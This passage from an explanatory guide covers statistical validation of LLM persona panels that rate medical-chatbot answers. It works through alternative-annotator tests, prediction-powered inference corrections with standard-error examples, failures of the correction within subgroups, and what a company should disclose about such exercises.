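The panel wins against two of the three physicians, so it passes. But it beat C only because of the allowance, since C matched the other physicians slightly more often than the panel did. When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. A company should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the results.

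In their main experiments, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. But results varied within a single task. When models assessed images of skin lesions, they passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. In ratings of emotional support for young queer people, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. The chatbot company should run a separate test for each kind of judgement it wants to hand over, such as spotting an emergency or checking a dose.

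A model can also pass when one label is very common. In a test on the consistency of summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and the model that passed gave similarly skewed scores. If 89% of the chatbot's answers are safe, a panel that labels every answer safe might also pass, even though it misses all the dangerous ones. A safety assessment should use the version of the test from Calderon and colleagues that gives rare labels more weight.

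The choice of physicians also affects the result. A model can pass easily against careless annotators, so the company should report how often its physicians agreed with each other. The test treats the physicians' collective view as the standard, so a panel will lose points for noticing a hazard that all of them overlook.

### Correct the average with a human sample

Even if the panel's ratings are biased, the company may be able to correct their average with prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines many predictions, in this case the panel's ratings, with a small number of human ratings.

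Suppose the personas alone rated 400 of the 450 scenarios, with an average danger of 6.1. Physicians and personas both rated the other 50, and the physicians' ratings were 0.8 lower on average. The corrected mean is

*6.1 − 0.8 = 5.3*

Both parts are uncertain. If the 400 ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the 50 differences between physicians and personas have one of 1.5, then

*standard error = √(2.0²/400 + 1.5²/50) = √(0.010 + 0.045) = 0.23*

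The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 4.8 to 5.8. The uncorrected average of 6.1 lies outside it, so the company would have been wrong to report that figure as the physicians' view.

If the physicians' own ratings also had a standard deviation of 2.0, using their 50 ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.28. To reach 0.23 without the personas, they would have to rate about 73 scenarios, 23 more than they did. Ten times as many persona ratings would reduce the standard error only to 0.21, whereas doubling the human sample would reduce it to 0.18. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much the differences between people and the model vary.

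Personas that follow the physicians' ratings poorly can make the estimate worse. If the differences had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would be 0.44, and the company would do better to ignore the personas. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that avoids this problem by multiplying every persona rating by a number, *λ*:

*corrected mean = λ × (average persona rating on the 400) + average of (physician's rating − λ × persona's rating) on the 50*

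Setting *λ* to 1 gives the simple correction above, and setting it to 0 uses only the physicians' ratings. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the personas are biased, and a well-chosen *λ* makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the physicians' ratings alone.

The simple version works only if the 50 shared scenarios are a random sample of the whole set. If the physicians rated the 50 most alarming answers, the average difference between their ratings and the personas' ratings may not apply to the other 400. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a fixed sampling scheme, though newer ones allow earlier results to determine what people rate next.

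If the company uses persona ratings to study whether longer answers are more dangerous, errors in the ratings can distort the estimated relationship, just as they can distort averages. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes related corrections that also use a sample of human labels.

The company shouldn't use persona results to decide how many people to recruit for a study, either. *Plausible but Not Valid* finds that simulated answers are too consistent with one another, which makes effects look larger than they are. A study planned around those effects would recruit too few people.

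### Why the correction can fail for a subgroup

A correction that is right on average can make the error worse for some patients. Suppose that 45 of the 50 shared scenarios involve fluent English speakers, and that the physicians' ratings for these are 1.0 lower than the personas'. In the other five, the patient speaks little English and the physicians' ratings are 1.0 higher. The average difference is still

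*(45 × −1.0 + 5 × 1.0) ÷ 50 = −0.8*

Subtracting 0.8 from every persona rating would bring the overall average close to the physicians'. But the personas already underrated the danger to patients with little English by 1.0, and the subtraction would increase that error to 1.8.

Five scenarios are too few to calculate a separate correction for this group. If its differences also had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the correction would be 1.5 ÷ √5, or 0.67. Reducing this to 0.2 would take about 56 shared scenarios. The company should have physicians rate extra scenarios from any group it is worried about, then weight each group by its share of all the scenarios when it calculates the overall average.

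### What the company should disclose

The reviewer can run these checks only if the company has kept and shared enough information. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present 14 items that studies using language models should report. They chose the items in a two-round Delphi study, which ended with a vote by 80 experts. An item needed the support of more than two-thirds of them. The checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, covers most of what a reviewer of a persona exercise would need, but a panel calls for a few additions:

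| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact base models, dates of use, settings and number of runs | One product name can cover several versions that behave differently |
| Full text of every persona and task prompt | Others can repeat the exercise and swap details |
| Who chose the personas, how they revised them and what stake they have in the result | The choice of personas can tilt the answer |
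| Every first-round answer | Later rounds can erase a correct minority view |
| Discarded runs, and the reasons for discarding them | The company may have kept only the results it liked |
| Who reviewed the output, how they chose what to review and how often they disagreed | "Reviewed by physicians" could mean that one physician skimmed ten answers |

Selective reporting can do damage even when every published answer is genuine. Suppose the company runs its panel five times, and the panel's average estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the company publishes only the lowest result, that figure will on average be about 3.5 points below the mean of many runs. Lorenz and Fritz disclose that the runs in their paper cost about $530, and that the total was roughly $1,200 including preliminary and discarded runs. They are more open than usual, but the company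 should publish the discarded answers as well as their cost.

Researchers often don't publish all the personas they used. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 studies from leading AI conferences and found that some shared a few examples instead of the full set. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas represented the intended population, and none included a statement about how the researchers' own backgrounds might have influenced their choices. The paper recommends releasing every persona and documenting how the researchers made them.

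Professional rules now cover AI-generated responses too. AAPOR's 2026 code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, doesn't treat these responses as coming from "participants", and researchers may not call a collection of them a survey or poll. Researchers must label the responses and explain how they generated them. If the chatbot company asked 450 simulated patients for opinions, it couldn't say it had surveyed 450 patients. The market research industry's 2025 international code also requires researchers to tell the public when they have used synthetic data, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

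Full publication isn't always wise. A hospital's ransomware assessment, for example, might list its weakest defences. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure in AI risk modelling, and a hospital could apply the idea by giving its regulator the complete record and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

Even a complete record may not let someone reproduce the results. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that companies can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, and that the same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero. The chatbot company should therefore keep the raw answers as well as the prompts, so a later reviewer can at least recalculate the averages and read what each persona wrote.
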